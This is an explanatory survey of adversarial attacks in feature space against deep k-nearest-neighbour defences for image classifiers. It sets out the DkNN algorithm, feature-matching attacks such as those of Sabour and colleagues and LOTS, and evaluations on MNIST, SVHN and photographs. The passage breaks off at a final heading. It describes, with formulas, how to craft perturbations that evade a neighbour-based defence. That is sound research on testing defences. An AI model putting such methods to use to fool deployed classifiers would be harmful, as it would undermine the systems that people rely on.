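# Attacks in feature space on deep nearest-neighbour defences

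## What does a deep nearest-neighbour defence check?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, the input is an image that a person sees as the same digit or road sign before and after the change, but the model classifies differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the modern work to 2013, when two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation produces such inputs. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and attackers have broken most of them.

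A deep nearest-neighbour defence compares each input with the training examples that a neural network processes most similarly at several of its layers, and treats the network's prediction as unreliable if those examples do not support it. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN), Papernot and McDaniel (2018) introduced the version that later research on attacks started from. An attack in feature space targets this comparison by perturbing an image until the network's internal representation of it lies among those of training examples from the wrong class. Most of the direct evidence on such attacks comes from small image datasets, chiefly MNIST, which consists of grey 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and is one of the easiest tasks in the field, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

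### How large may the change be?

Write x for the original image, y for its true label and x′ for the changed image. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, separate two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives x′ any label other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Either goal would be trivial without a limit on the change, since the attacker could simply replace a 3 with a picture of an 8. So researchers set a budget for the perturbation δ = x′ − x, and they usually measure it in one of two ways:

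$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, with each pixel as one coordinate. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.2, the L-infinity size is 0.2 but the L2 size is 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. If the attacker only turns one black pixel white, both sizes are 1, which is small for an L2 budget on MNIST but far above any usual L-infinity budget.

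These figures are for pixel values between 0 and 1, the convention in nearly all of this research. Image files usually store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 0.2 is 51 steps on that scale. A common budget for small colour photographs is much smaller, at 0.031, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give as 8/256 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. L2 sizes from different papers are not always comparable, because Athalye and colleagues normalise theirs by the number of pixels, while He and colleagues report the plain L2 length given above.

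*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) treats the limit on perturbation size as a proxy for imperceptibility. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) concede that this limit may match human perception poorly and may not apply to many real-world cases, but they keep it for consistent comparison with earlier work.

### Representations and the neighbour vote

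A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer applies a non-linear transformation to the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces one score per class. The vector that layer λ produces for an input x is the input's representation at that layer, written f_λ(x). Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST network has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final layer with ten outputs, one per digit. The filter sizes they list imply that a 784-pixel image becomes 12,544 numbers after the first layer, then 3,200, then 128, then 10. Early layers detect low-level features such as simple shapes, while the representations in later layers are closer to the class itself.

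The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or kNN, is a much simpler device. It keeps the labelled training examples, finds the k closest to a new input, and returns the label that is most common among them. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, write the rule as

$$\mathrm{knn}(x)=\mathrm{Maj}\left(y_{\pi_1(x)},\dots,y_{\pi_k(x)}\right)$$

where π₁(x) is the index of the nearest training example, π₂(x) that of the second nearest and so on, and Maj picks the commonest label. On raw pixels the method scales badly and its accuracy on most real data is low. Even on MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 experiments put it at 95.74%, against 99.24% for a small neural network. Part of the trouble is that pixel distance is a poor measure of likeness: a 4 that someone has moved a few pixels to the left may lie further from the original 4 than some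 9 does. The obvious remedy is to let the network supply the representations and to look for neighbours among those. In the same experiments DkNN, which does this, reached 98.83%.

### The procedure

Papernot and McDaniel train the network as usual and change only how the system makes predictions. After training, they run every training example through the network and store its representation at each layer, along with its label.

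For a new input x, the algorithm computes all of x's representations and then searches each layer separately for the k training examples whose representations there are closest. Papernot and McDaniel chose k = 75 by grid search. The algorithm measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths. If two vectors u and v are scaled to length 1, their squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so the nearest vectors by angle are also the nearest by distance, and an attacker can use whichever measure is more convenient. An exact search through vectors with thousands of entries would be slow, so the algorithm uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar vectors into the same bucket with high probability. It then searches only the matching buckets, so it sometimes misses a true neighbour.

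From this search the algorithm needs only the labels. Let Ω_λ be the collection of k labels found at layer λ, repeats included. The nonconformity of x with a candidate label j is the number of neighbours, over all l layers, whose label is something else:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}\right|$$

With four layers and k = 75, the count ranges from 0 to 300. Each neighbour either has label j or adds one to the count, so the label with the lowest nonconformity is the most common one among the neighbours from all layers combined. Every layer has equal weight.

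A count of 40 dissenters out of 300 means little by itself. On clean digits it might be alarming, on blurry photographs quite ordinary. The calibration set supplies the yardstick. It consists of labelled examples from the same source as the training data that played no part in training: 750 images for MNIST and for SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View), and 850 for GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). Training images would not serve, because each would turn up as its own nearest neighbour at every layer and make the counts too low. For each calibration image the algorithm computes the nonconformity with the image's true label. Call the resulting collection A. The empirical p-value of label j for the new input is then

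$$p_j(x)=\frac{\left|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\geq\alpha(x,j)\}\right|}{|A|}$$

or, in words, the share of calibration examples that fit their own true label no better than x fits j. The algorithm puts out three things. The prediction is the label with the largest p-value. The credibility is that largest p-value. The confidence is 1 minus the second-largest.

This method comes from conformal prediction, a statistical framework for attaching valid error estimates to a classifier's answers. These estimates are valid on the assumption that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and adversarial examples break that assumption by design. The framework therefore does not guarantee that adversarial inputs will score low, so this has to be tested experimentally.

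DkNN barely changes accuracy on ordinary data. Papernot and McDaniel report 99.1% with DkNN and 99.2% for the network alone on MNIST, 90.9% and 90.6% on SVHN, and 93.6% and 93.4% on GTSRB.

### A worked case

Suppose a network has two layers and k = 5, so each input has ten neighbours in all. Its calibration set has ten images, with nonconformities 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. Three new images each look more or less like the digit 4.

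| Labels of the ten neighbours | Nonconformity with "4" | Calibration values at least as large | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten 4s | 0 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| nine 4s, one 9 | 1 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| seven 4s, three 9s | 3 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

DkNN predicts "4" every time. A single neighbour with a different label lowers credibility from 1.0 to 0.4, because six of the ten calibration images had no such neighbours. The size of the drop therefore depends on the calibration data. An image with five 4s and five 9s among its neighbours would have a nonconformity of 5 with both labels, more than any calibration image has. Every label would then get a p-value of 0, so credibility would be 0 and the prediction would be a tie, which the formula gives no way to break. Papernot and McDaniel say ties are rare in practice.

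By contrast, confidence is 1.0 in all three rows of the table, because the runner-up label, "9", has a nonconformity of 7 or more and hence a p-value of 0. Confidence tends to be high on easy tasks because a runner-up can hold at most half of the pooled votes. Its p-value therefore counts only those calibration images for which at least half of the neighbours contradicted the true label, and an easy task has very few of them. Papernot and McDaniel measured high confidence on a large majority of inputs and relied mainly on credibility.

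Credibility should expose inputs for which the training data are no guide. The usual alternative is the softmax score, which converts the network's last-layer outputs into numbers that add up to 1 and are treated as probabilities. Papernot and McDaniel object that a network often gives an adversarial example a higher softmax score than the legitimate image. They also compared the two measures on harmless inputs from outside the training distribution. When they gave the MNIST system pictures of letters, which it could only misclassify as digits, the mean credibility was 6% and the mean softmax score 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. Nobody had designed these inputs to raise credibility, so the results don't show whether it stays low under an attack that tries to raise it.

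### Why an attacker should find this hard

The case for DkNN as a defence is that an adversarial image's representation must move from the correct class to the wrong one somewhere inside the network. The image differs little from the original, so its pixels still resemble the correct class, yet the network outputs the wrong one. This shift is easy to produce in an ordinary network, because each non-linear layer can magnify a small change further and nothing checks the intermediate layers. DkNN checks the image's neighbours at those layers. If they are 4s at the early layers and 9s at the late ones, some will conflict with whichever label is considered.

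Papernot and McDaniel reason that, to evade the defence, an attacker has to align the input with training examples of the wrong class at every layer, including the first. The first layer computes low-level features close to the pixels, with no earlier non-linearities to exploit, so making its output resemble that of a 9 should require drawing something rather like a 9. A human would then also read the image as a 9, and it would no longer count as adversarial.

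An attacker can change DkNN's prediction without winning every layer, because nonconformity is a sum over layers. On the four-layer MNIST network, an attacker who leaves all 75 first-layer neighbours in the true class but moves the other 225 to a single wrong class gets that class predicted, by 225 votes to 75. In a set of examples that Sitawarin and Wagner showed in 2019, most neighbours of the attacked images came from the wrong class, but those at the first layer generally did not. The first layer can still lower the credibility, since 75 neighbours outside the predicted class may be more than most calibration images have. The claim that an attacker must win every layer is therefore about credibility, and it matters only if someone sets a threshold below which the system rejects the input, which the algorithm itself does not include.

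### Why the vote gives no gradient

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients. The attacker defines a loss that measures how close the network is to the desired mistake, then calculates how that loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Every layer is differentiable almost everywhere, so one backward pass through the network gives these gradients for all the pixels at once. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that brings the network closer to the mistake, recalculates, and repeats, keeping the total change within the allowed budget.

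This calculation does not work on a vote among neighbours. Let the threshold η be the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. A training example gets one vote if it lies within η of x and none if it lies beyond. Suppose that k = 5, that the fifth neighbour of an image lies at distance 3.0, and that a training example of the class the attacker wants lies at 3.2. A small change to the image brings that example to 3.1 and leaves the fifth neighbour at 3.0. The attacker has made progress, but the five neighbours and the count of dissenting labels are unchanged, so the gradient of the count is zero. When the example crosses the threshold, the count jumps by one, and there is no gradient at the jump. Credibility is a share computed from such counts, so it also changes in steps. The attacker cannot try every possible set of k neighbours either, because that search is intractable when k is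 large, as Sitawarin and Wagner note in their 2020 paper.

Athalye and colleagues call this condition shattered gradients and regard it as a reason for suspicion. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed that all nine were secure against fully informed attackers, but seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Using substitute gradients and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partially. A missing gradient hampers one method of search, but adversarial examples may still exist. In DkNN, only the last step lacks a useful gradient, while the network and the distances between representations remain differentiable.

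### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure has to be read in light of the attacker it was measured against. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which for Vassilev and colleagues covers the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 white-box attacker on DkNN knows the network's parameters, the training set, the value of k, the distance measure and the calibration set. The training set matters as much here as the parameters because the neighbours come from it. The calibration set matters less, but it lets the attacker work out an image's credibility before submitting it.

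He and colleagues distinguish two attackers within the white-box setting. A static attacker is unaware of the defence and attacks the undefended network with existing methods, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Vassilev and colleagues instead include knowledge of the defence in their definition of white-box. The distinction matters for DkNN because a static attack pushes the network's final output towards a wrong class without controlling where the earlier representations fall. Even a weak check on those layers may catch such an attack, so resisting it is little evidence that the defence is robust.

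An adaptive attack is a stricter test, but "adaptive" describes what the attacker knew, not how well the attacker used it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. They conclude that such attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack refutes a defence, whereas its designer has to show that none can succeed. Papernot and McDaniel tried an adaptive attack on DkNN that matches internal representations, and found the results encouraging.

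## How can one image be given another image's internal representation?

Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced the matching technique before DkNN existed, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), and did not design it to attack a defence. They showed that small changes to a photograph can give it nearly the same internal representation as an unrelated photograph, and called the resulting images feature adversaries. The attacker takes a source image, say of a car, and a guide image, say of a dog. The attacker then adjusts the car image's pixels until the network's activations at a chosen layer resemble those for the dog, while a person still sees the same car.

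### The optimisation

Let x be the source image, g the guide image and f_λ the network's representation at layer λ. The feature adversary x′ is the solution of

$$x'=\arg\min_{z}\;\|f_\lambda(z)-f_\lambda(g)\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|z-x\|_\infty<\delta$$

The first part pulls the representation towards the guide's, and the constraint keeps every pixel close to its original value. Sabour and colleagues fixed δ at 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.039 on the scale from 0 to 1, and used a larger δ only when targeting layers near the input. At δ = 10 they saw negligible distortion, and they saw little or no trace of the guide even in larger perturbations.

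They solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from its most recent gradients and keeps each variable between its own lower and upper bounds. Here, those bounds enforce the limit on each pixel. The objective is just a distance between two representations, with no class label or vote among neighbours, so it has the useful gradient that DkNN's vote lacks.

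### Whose neighbours does the altered image have?

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a convolutional network for the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet competition. Its layer FC7 produces 4,096 numbers, from which the network computes its class scores. Sabour and colleagues drew 100 random source-guide pairs and altered each source image to match its guide at FC7, with δ = 10. CaffeNet gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none the source's. On five other networks, between 97% and 100% got the guide's label. The objective did not include the label, so the wrong label is a by-product of matching the representations.

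A neighbour-based defence uses more than the label, so the altered images' neighbours matter more. Sabour and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of each altered image with those of its guide, leaving out the guide itself. On CaffeNet, all three were the same in 71% of 100 pairs, and at least two in 95%. On an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs, the figures were 91% and 100%. In a larger test with more than 20,000 pairs, only 8% of the altered images were still closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class.

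They also tested whether the altered images are outliers, which a detector might notice even if the neighbours are the right ones. Both tests start from the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and use 15 of them as reference points. One fits a Gaussian distribution to the reference points, moves its centre to the guide, and asks how probable the altered image is under it. The other compares directions. For reference points r₁ to r₁₅ and a candidate point z, it computes

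$$\Omega(z,g)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\frac{\langle r_i-z,\;r_i-g\rangle}{\|r_i-z\|\,\|r_i-g\|}$$

which is the average cosine between the directions in which z and g "look" at the same reference points. A value of 1 means that z has the same position relative to them as the guide. In both tests, at FC7 and at the last pooling layer, the altered images looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood. This is less independent evidence than it may seem, because any point close enough to the guide would pass both tests. They mainly confirm that the match is tight.

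### Why ordinary adversarial images are easier to catch

Sabour and colleagues compared their feature adversaries with the usual kind of adversarial image, which an older method produces by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the label to a chosen wrong one. That search succeeds as soon as the label changes, wherever the representation lies, so the image gets the wrong class's label without lying close to that class's members. For feature adversaries, the average distance to the three nearest neighbours was similar to the distance to the nearest one, as expected of points in the same cluster. For label-changing images, the two distances were not well correlated, and a Gaussian around the nearest neighbour described the image poorly.

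The two kinds of image also differ in which of the network's units they activate. At any layer, only some units are active, meaning their output is above zero. Sabour and colleagues measured the overlap between the units active for the source image and those active for the altered image, dividing the number active for both by the number active for either.

| CaffeNet layer | Overlap with source, feature adversaries | Overlap with source, label-changing images |
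|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 78% | 94% |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 60% | 85% |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

A label-changing image thus keeps most of the source's activity through all the convolutional layers. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) likewise reports that adversarial images move steadily away from their correct class as they pass through a network, and lie among the wrong classes only in its deep layers.

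A check on neighbours catches label-changing images more easily because many of their neighbours are likely to have a different label from the predicted one. A label-changing image still resembles its source at the early layers, so its neighbours there should come mostly from the true class. At the late layers, the smallest sufficient perturbation leaves it not far past the boundary between two classes, where the neighbours are likely to be mixed. Both effects raise the nonconformity. Isolation alone does not, because DkNN ignores how far away the neighbours are. An isolated image whose 75 nearest neighbours were all 9s would get a perfect score for "9" at that layer.

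A feature adversary, by contrast, takes over the guide's neighbours if the match is close enough, and the triangle inequality shows how close that is. Suppose the guide's k nearest training examples all share its label. Let a be the distance from the guide to the k-th of them, b the distance from the guide to the nearest example with any other label, and r the distance between the guide and the altered image. Then those k examples lie within a + r of the altered image, and every example with another label lies at least b − r away. So if

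$$r<\frac{b-a}{2}$$

all k neighbours of the altered image have the guide's label too. Say that the guide's 75th neighbour is at distance 20, the first example from another class at 30, and the source image at 40. A match that brings the altered image within 5 of the guide is then sure to win all 75 votes at that layer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a looser match may also do.

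### Early layers are much harder to match

In this example the attacker has to reduce the distance to the guide from 40 to 5, about 0.12 of the original distance. Whether that is possible depends heavily on the layer. Sabour and colleagues report the ratio of the final distance to the original, where 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. The last column is for the same experiment on an untrained CaffeNet, whose random weights form perpendicular vectors of length 1.

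| Layer targeted | Numbers in the representation | Trained, δ = 5 | Trained, δ = 10 | Trained, δ = 25 | Random weights, δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Norm2 | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

At FC7 the usual budget of 10 removes 88% of the distance. At Conv2, the second convolutional layer, it removes only a third, and even δ = 25 leaves almost half. The attacker has to match only 4,096 numbers at FC7, but at Conv2 there are more numbers to match than the 154,587 pixel values in a CaffeNet image. This difference in size can't be the whole explanation, because Sabour and colleagues got closer to the guide at Conv3, with 64,896 numbers, than at Norm2, with 43,264.

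The figures partly support Papernot and McDaniel's argument that an attacker will struggle at the first layers. They also show that matching one layer doesn't match the layers before it. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the representations at successive layers, the reconstructions resembled the source at lower layers and the guide at higher ones, and the change usually began at the layer that the optimisation had targeted. If an attacker matches only FC7, DkNN should therefore still find source-like neighbours at the earlier layers, which keep the credibility low even if the prediction changes.

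### Is it a product of training?

The random-weight column suggests that much of the effect comes from the architecture. At FC7, the untrained network with perpendicular weights was as easy to manipulate as the trained one. With ordinary random weights, the ratio was 0.26 at δ = 10, which is worse for the attacker but still a large shift. Sabour and colleagues say only that the network's structure may be one significant factor.

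They also tested a popular explanation of adversarial examples, namely that networks behave too much like linear functions, so that many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. If that explained feature adversaries, one could replace the network by its linear approximation around the source image,

$$f_\lambda(z)\approx f_\lambda(x)+J\,(z-x)$$

where J holds the derivative of each number in the representation with respect to each pixel, and solve the matching problem on that approximation instead. Images made this way never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance. The full optimisation, which recomputes the gradient as the image changes, reached 50% or less at every layer down to Conv2 once the budget was large enough. So the attack depends on following the network's curvature, and a single gradient step from the source doesn't achieve the same: images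 from a one-step version of the attack fitted the guide's neighbourhood less well.

### Steering towards any target

L-BFGS is slow, and a guide image is a narrow choice of target. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, dropped both limits. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), takes any vector t of the right length as its target and follows the gradient of

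$$\tfrac12\,\|t-f_\lambda(x)\|_2^2$$

with respect to the pixels. At each step the algorithm divides the gradient by its largest entry, so that no pixel changes by more than 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, subtracts the result from the image and clips the pixels to the valid range. It checks a version rounded to whole numbers and stops when that version's representation is close enough to t. The vector t can be the representation of one image, but it can equally be the average over many images of a class, or a pattern that no image produces.

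Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on face recognition, where systems normally compare distances between representations. Their system stored a template for each person, the mean FC7 representation of up to 50 photographs, and accepted a new photograph if its representation lay within a threshold distance of the template. They set the threshold so that the system would accept one in a thousand impostors who made no effort to fool it. They then altered photographs of twelve people, trying to make the system accept each as every other person among the 2,622 in the VGG Face dataset, with at most 500 steps per attempt.

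About 98% of the attempts against the network's own classifier succeeded. All of the attempts succeeded against the two systems that compared representations, one by Euclidean distance and one by cosine distance, and they needed less visible changes. Cosine distance gave the more accurate face recognition but was also the easiest to attack. DkNN also compares representations by cosine similarity, so the result is a reason for concern about any defence that relies on distances at a late layer. It is limited as evidence against DkNN because the face systems checked only one layer, and because Rozsa and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation only through the number of steps. They measured visibility afterwards, with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For the six people from outside the dataset, the mean score was between 0.989 and 0.996 on the cosine system.

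Artificial targets are still in use. *PA-Attack* (2026), which attacks models that process both images and text, pushes the image encoder's features towards a prototype chosen to be unlike the original image, because this gives the search a stable direction.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a ready-made version of feature matching in CleverHans, a widely used collection of attack code. The user sets the perturbation budget, the step size, the number of steps and the layer to match. Papernot and McDaniel used feature adversaries in their own adaptive test of DkNN.

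### Does a match in one network carry over to another?

Everything so far assumes a white-box attacker, who has access to the network. An attacker without access can craft images on a substitute network and try them on the real one. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their feature adversaries on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, redesigned the attack to transfer better between models. They kept the Euclidean distance at one layer as the loss but replaced L-BFGS with ten small steps along an accumulated gradient, which smooths out directions peculiar to a single step. For each source image, they picked a wrong class at random and chose as the target the library example of that class whose representation was furthest from the source's.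 Each pixel could change by up to 0.07, nearly twice Sabour and colleagues' usual limit.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Inkawhich and colleagues made the images using DenseNet-121 and tested them on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 gave the intended wrong label in 75.1% of cases, against 42.5% for the best attack that worked on class scores. Success depended heavily on the choice of layer, and the best layers were those at which the substitute network already separated the classes well. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 misclassified 80.6% of the images but gave the intended label to only 2.6%, compared with 2.3% for the older attack. They attribute this to the ImageNet networks, which are less accurate and arrange their classes differently from one another, so moving an image towards one dog in one network may not move it towards dogs in general.

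This failure does not protect DkNN from an attacker who has the network, because the defence searches for neighbours in that same network's representations and the match only has to hold there.

### Feature matching in current vision models

Most large vision models are now transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. Many systems are built on the single vector, or embedding, that such a model computes for a whole image. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) applied plain gradient descent to the same squared distance as Sabour and colleagues. Their main target was ImageBind, which uses a version of CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together. They report success on every image they tried, with changes that a viewer doesn't notice, and show examples from five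 other transformer families. Random perturbations hardly moved the embedding, while the directions that gradient descent found changed it about a hundred times faster. Unlike Sabour and colleagues on CaffeNet, they found that a linear approximation worked well locally, and the embedding moved roughly in a straight line between the original image and the matched one.

Salman and colleagues set no fixed limit on pixel changes, but a later study from the same group, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (Shams, Islam and colleagues, 2025), limited each change to 0.02 or 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. It used medical images, mainly photographs of the retina. On one retina dataset, a transformer's accuracy fell from 81.3% to about 5%. Across all the datasets, 73% to 86% of the altered images received the target image's true label. Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.10 made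 almost no difference on the retina images. The altered images had a mean cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.93 with their targets and 0.20 to 0.37 with their own originals.

Shams and colleagues also noticed that adding random noise changes the labels of matched images much more often than those of unaltered images, and they propose using this to detect matched images. They give no detection rates, and an attacker who knew of the detector could include the noise in the optimisation.

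Neither study looks up nearest neighbours, and both match only the final embedding, so they provide little evidence about the early layers, where CaffeNet resisted. Recent attacks that craft images on CLIP and transfer them to commercial chatbots also focus on the end of the network. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes aligning features on substitute models such as CLIP as a common approach and criticises it for focusing narrowly on the last layer.

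Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, matters more here than the switch to transformers. According to *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), images with similar representations in such networks also look alike to people, which isn't true of ordinary networks. If so, giving an image of a car the representation of a dog should require making it look somewhat like a dog. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested a related claim on six CLIP-type encoders. They pushed each image's embedding towards that of a written target, such as the name of an object, and then used a separate image classifier to measure the evidence of the target in the image. For comparison, images in which half of every pixel's value came from a real picture of the target scored 5.37.

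With changes of up to 4 out of 255, all six encoders produced almost no evidence of the target, with scores between 0.08 and 0.39. At 64 out of 255, which is very visible, the four adversarially trained encoders produced markedly more evidence than ordinary CLIP, and the best of them scored 5.24. In ordinary CLIP, how far an image's embedding had moved towards the target did not predict at all how much of the target the classifier would find. A close match in an ordinary encoder therefore shows only how that encoder represents the image, which may contain nothing that another network would recognise.

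### Handwritten digits and small images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs, but most tests of DkNN used small images, on which feature matching was less reliable. Sabour and colleagues report that it did not always work on hand-drawn characters and low-resolution pictures. With LeNet, a small early convolutional network, it succeeded on some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For others, they had to loosen the limit on pixel changes until traces of the guide became visible, which defeats the purpose. They had a similar problem with a CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles. Matching its class scores was easy, but attempts to match FC7 often ended far from the guide.

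They acknowledge that their explanations are guesses. The depth of the network, the size of the image region each unit responds to, and the kind of image may each matter. A digit image is also mostly black background, where a faint grey stroke is far more visible than in a photograph of a street. A failed match on MNIST could therefore mean that the defence is strong, or only that this attack is weak on digits.

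## Why did the first attack designed against the defence appear to fail?

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN with three static attacks and one adaptive attack. The static attacks fooled DkNN less often than they fooled the plain network, and DkNN gave most of the altered images low credibility. The adaptive attack succeeded on only a fifth of MNIST images, and Papernot and McDaniel thought those images had become hard for a person to read too. They concluded that DkNN is robust to the adaptive attacks they considered. How far that conclusion extends to other attacks depends on how strong their adaptive attack was.

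### Attacks on the plain network

All three static attacks follow the gradient of the plain network's loss and ignore the neighbours. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel once, by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the usual gradient attack in many small steps, on MNIST 100 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.25. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write its objective as

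$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where Z(x′)_i is the score that the network gives class i before the softmax, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and c balances the size of the change against the change of label. The constant κ sets how large a lead for t the attack rewards. Papernot and McDaniel used κ = 0, so the search gains nothing by moving the image beyond the point where t draws level.

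The table gives the share of attacked images that still received the correct label. The DkNN column counts predictions only, whatever their credibility.

| Dataset | Attack | Budget (L-infinity) | Plain network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | none fixed | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
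| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | none fixed | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | CW | none fixed | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN recovers the true label when enough neighbours at the first layers still come from the true class. On MNIST, it did so for nearly all of the CW images but only about one in six of the BIM images. Papernot and McDaniel found that CW images had particularly few neighbours with the network's predicted label. They suspect that BIM, by contrast, gives an image some real characteristics of the wrong class.

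The 94.4% is therefore partly due to setting κ to 0. Tramèr and colleagues observe that CW-type attacks leave images abnormally close to the boundary between classes, while attacks that maximise the loss produce abnormally high confidence. Either abnormality makes the images easy to detect, and an attacker can avoid both. Raising κ would have been a simple further test that requires no knowledge of DkNN. Athalye and colleagues report that a related detector, which uses the distances from an input to its neighbours, missed high-confidence adversarial images even though the attacker did not know the detector existed. The detector's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, which failed.

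Credibility was the stronger part of the static result. It was below 0.5 for most of the attacked images, whereas the softmax score for the wrong class was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. When DkNN did give an attacked image high credibility, it had often recovered the true label. But credibility ranks an input against the calibration images, so up to about half of all ordinary images from the same source can also fall below 0.5. On SVHN, clean images had credibilities across the whole range. Without a cut-off for rejecting inputs, the static tests give no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

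### Matching the first layer

Papernot and McDaniel didn't want the defence to depend on secrecy, so for the adaptive test they assumed a strong attacker, perhaps an insider, who knows the defender's training set. The attack on a test image x has three steps.

1. Run x through the network and record its representation at the first layer. Among the examples of all other classes, find the one whose first-layer representation is closest, and take it as the guide g.
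2. Use the feature-adversary method to change the pixels of x, within an L-infinity budget, so that its first-layer representation approaches that of g.
3. Give the result to DkNN and count a success if the prediction is no longer the original class.

The attack includes no term for the other layers, because every later layer computes its output from the first. If h_λ stands for everything the network does between layer 1 and layer λ, then f_λ(x) = h_λ(f_1(x)), and so

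$$f_1(x')=f_1(g)\;\Rightarrow\;f_\lambda(x')=f_\lambda(g)\quad\text{for every layer }\lambda$$

If x′ matched the guide exactly at the first layer, it would have the same neighbours as the guide at every layer, and so the same prediction and credibility. The guide is the closest example to x from another class, a choice meant to make the match easier because that example already looks somewhat like x.

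The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST inputs with a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN inputs with a budget of 0.1. Because it succeeded on most SVHN inputs, the claim of robustness there depends entirely on what the successful images looked like.

These rates are also low compared with the static results. BIM had a smaller budget on MNIST, 0.25, and DkNN mislabelled 83.2% of its images. On SVHN, BIM had half the budget of the adaptive attack and caused errors on 82.1%. DkNN would have mislabelled about 1% of the MNIST images and 9% of the SVHN images without any attack, but the gap on MNIST is far too large for that to explain it. An attacker who knows the defence can always use BIM, so an attack with full knowledge should never do worse than BIM at changing the prediction. The adaptive attack's worse result suggests a poor method of attack rather than a strong defence.

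A feature adversary could still be more useful to the attacker than a BIM image if it had higher credibility. But Papernot and McDaniel defined success by the prediction alone. To defend DkNN, they pointed to low credibility in the test with static attacks, but to the appearance of the images in the test with the adaptive attack.

### Had the images become ambiguous?

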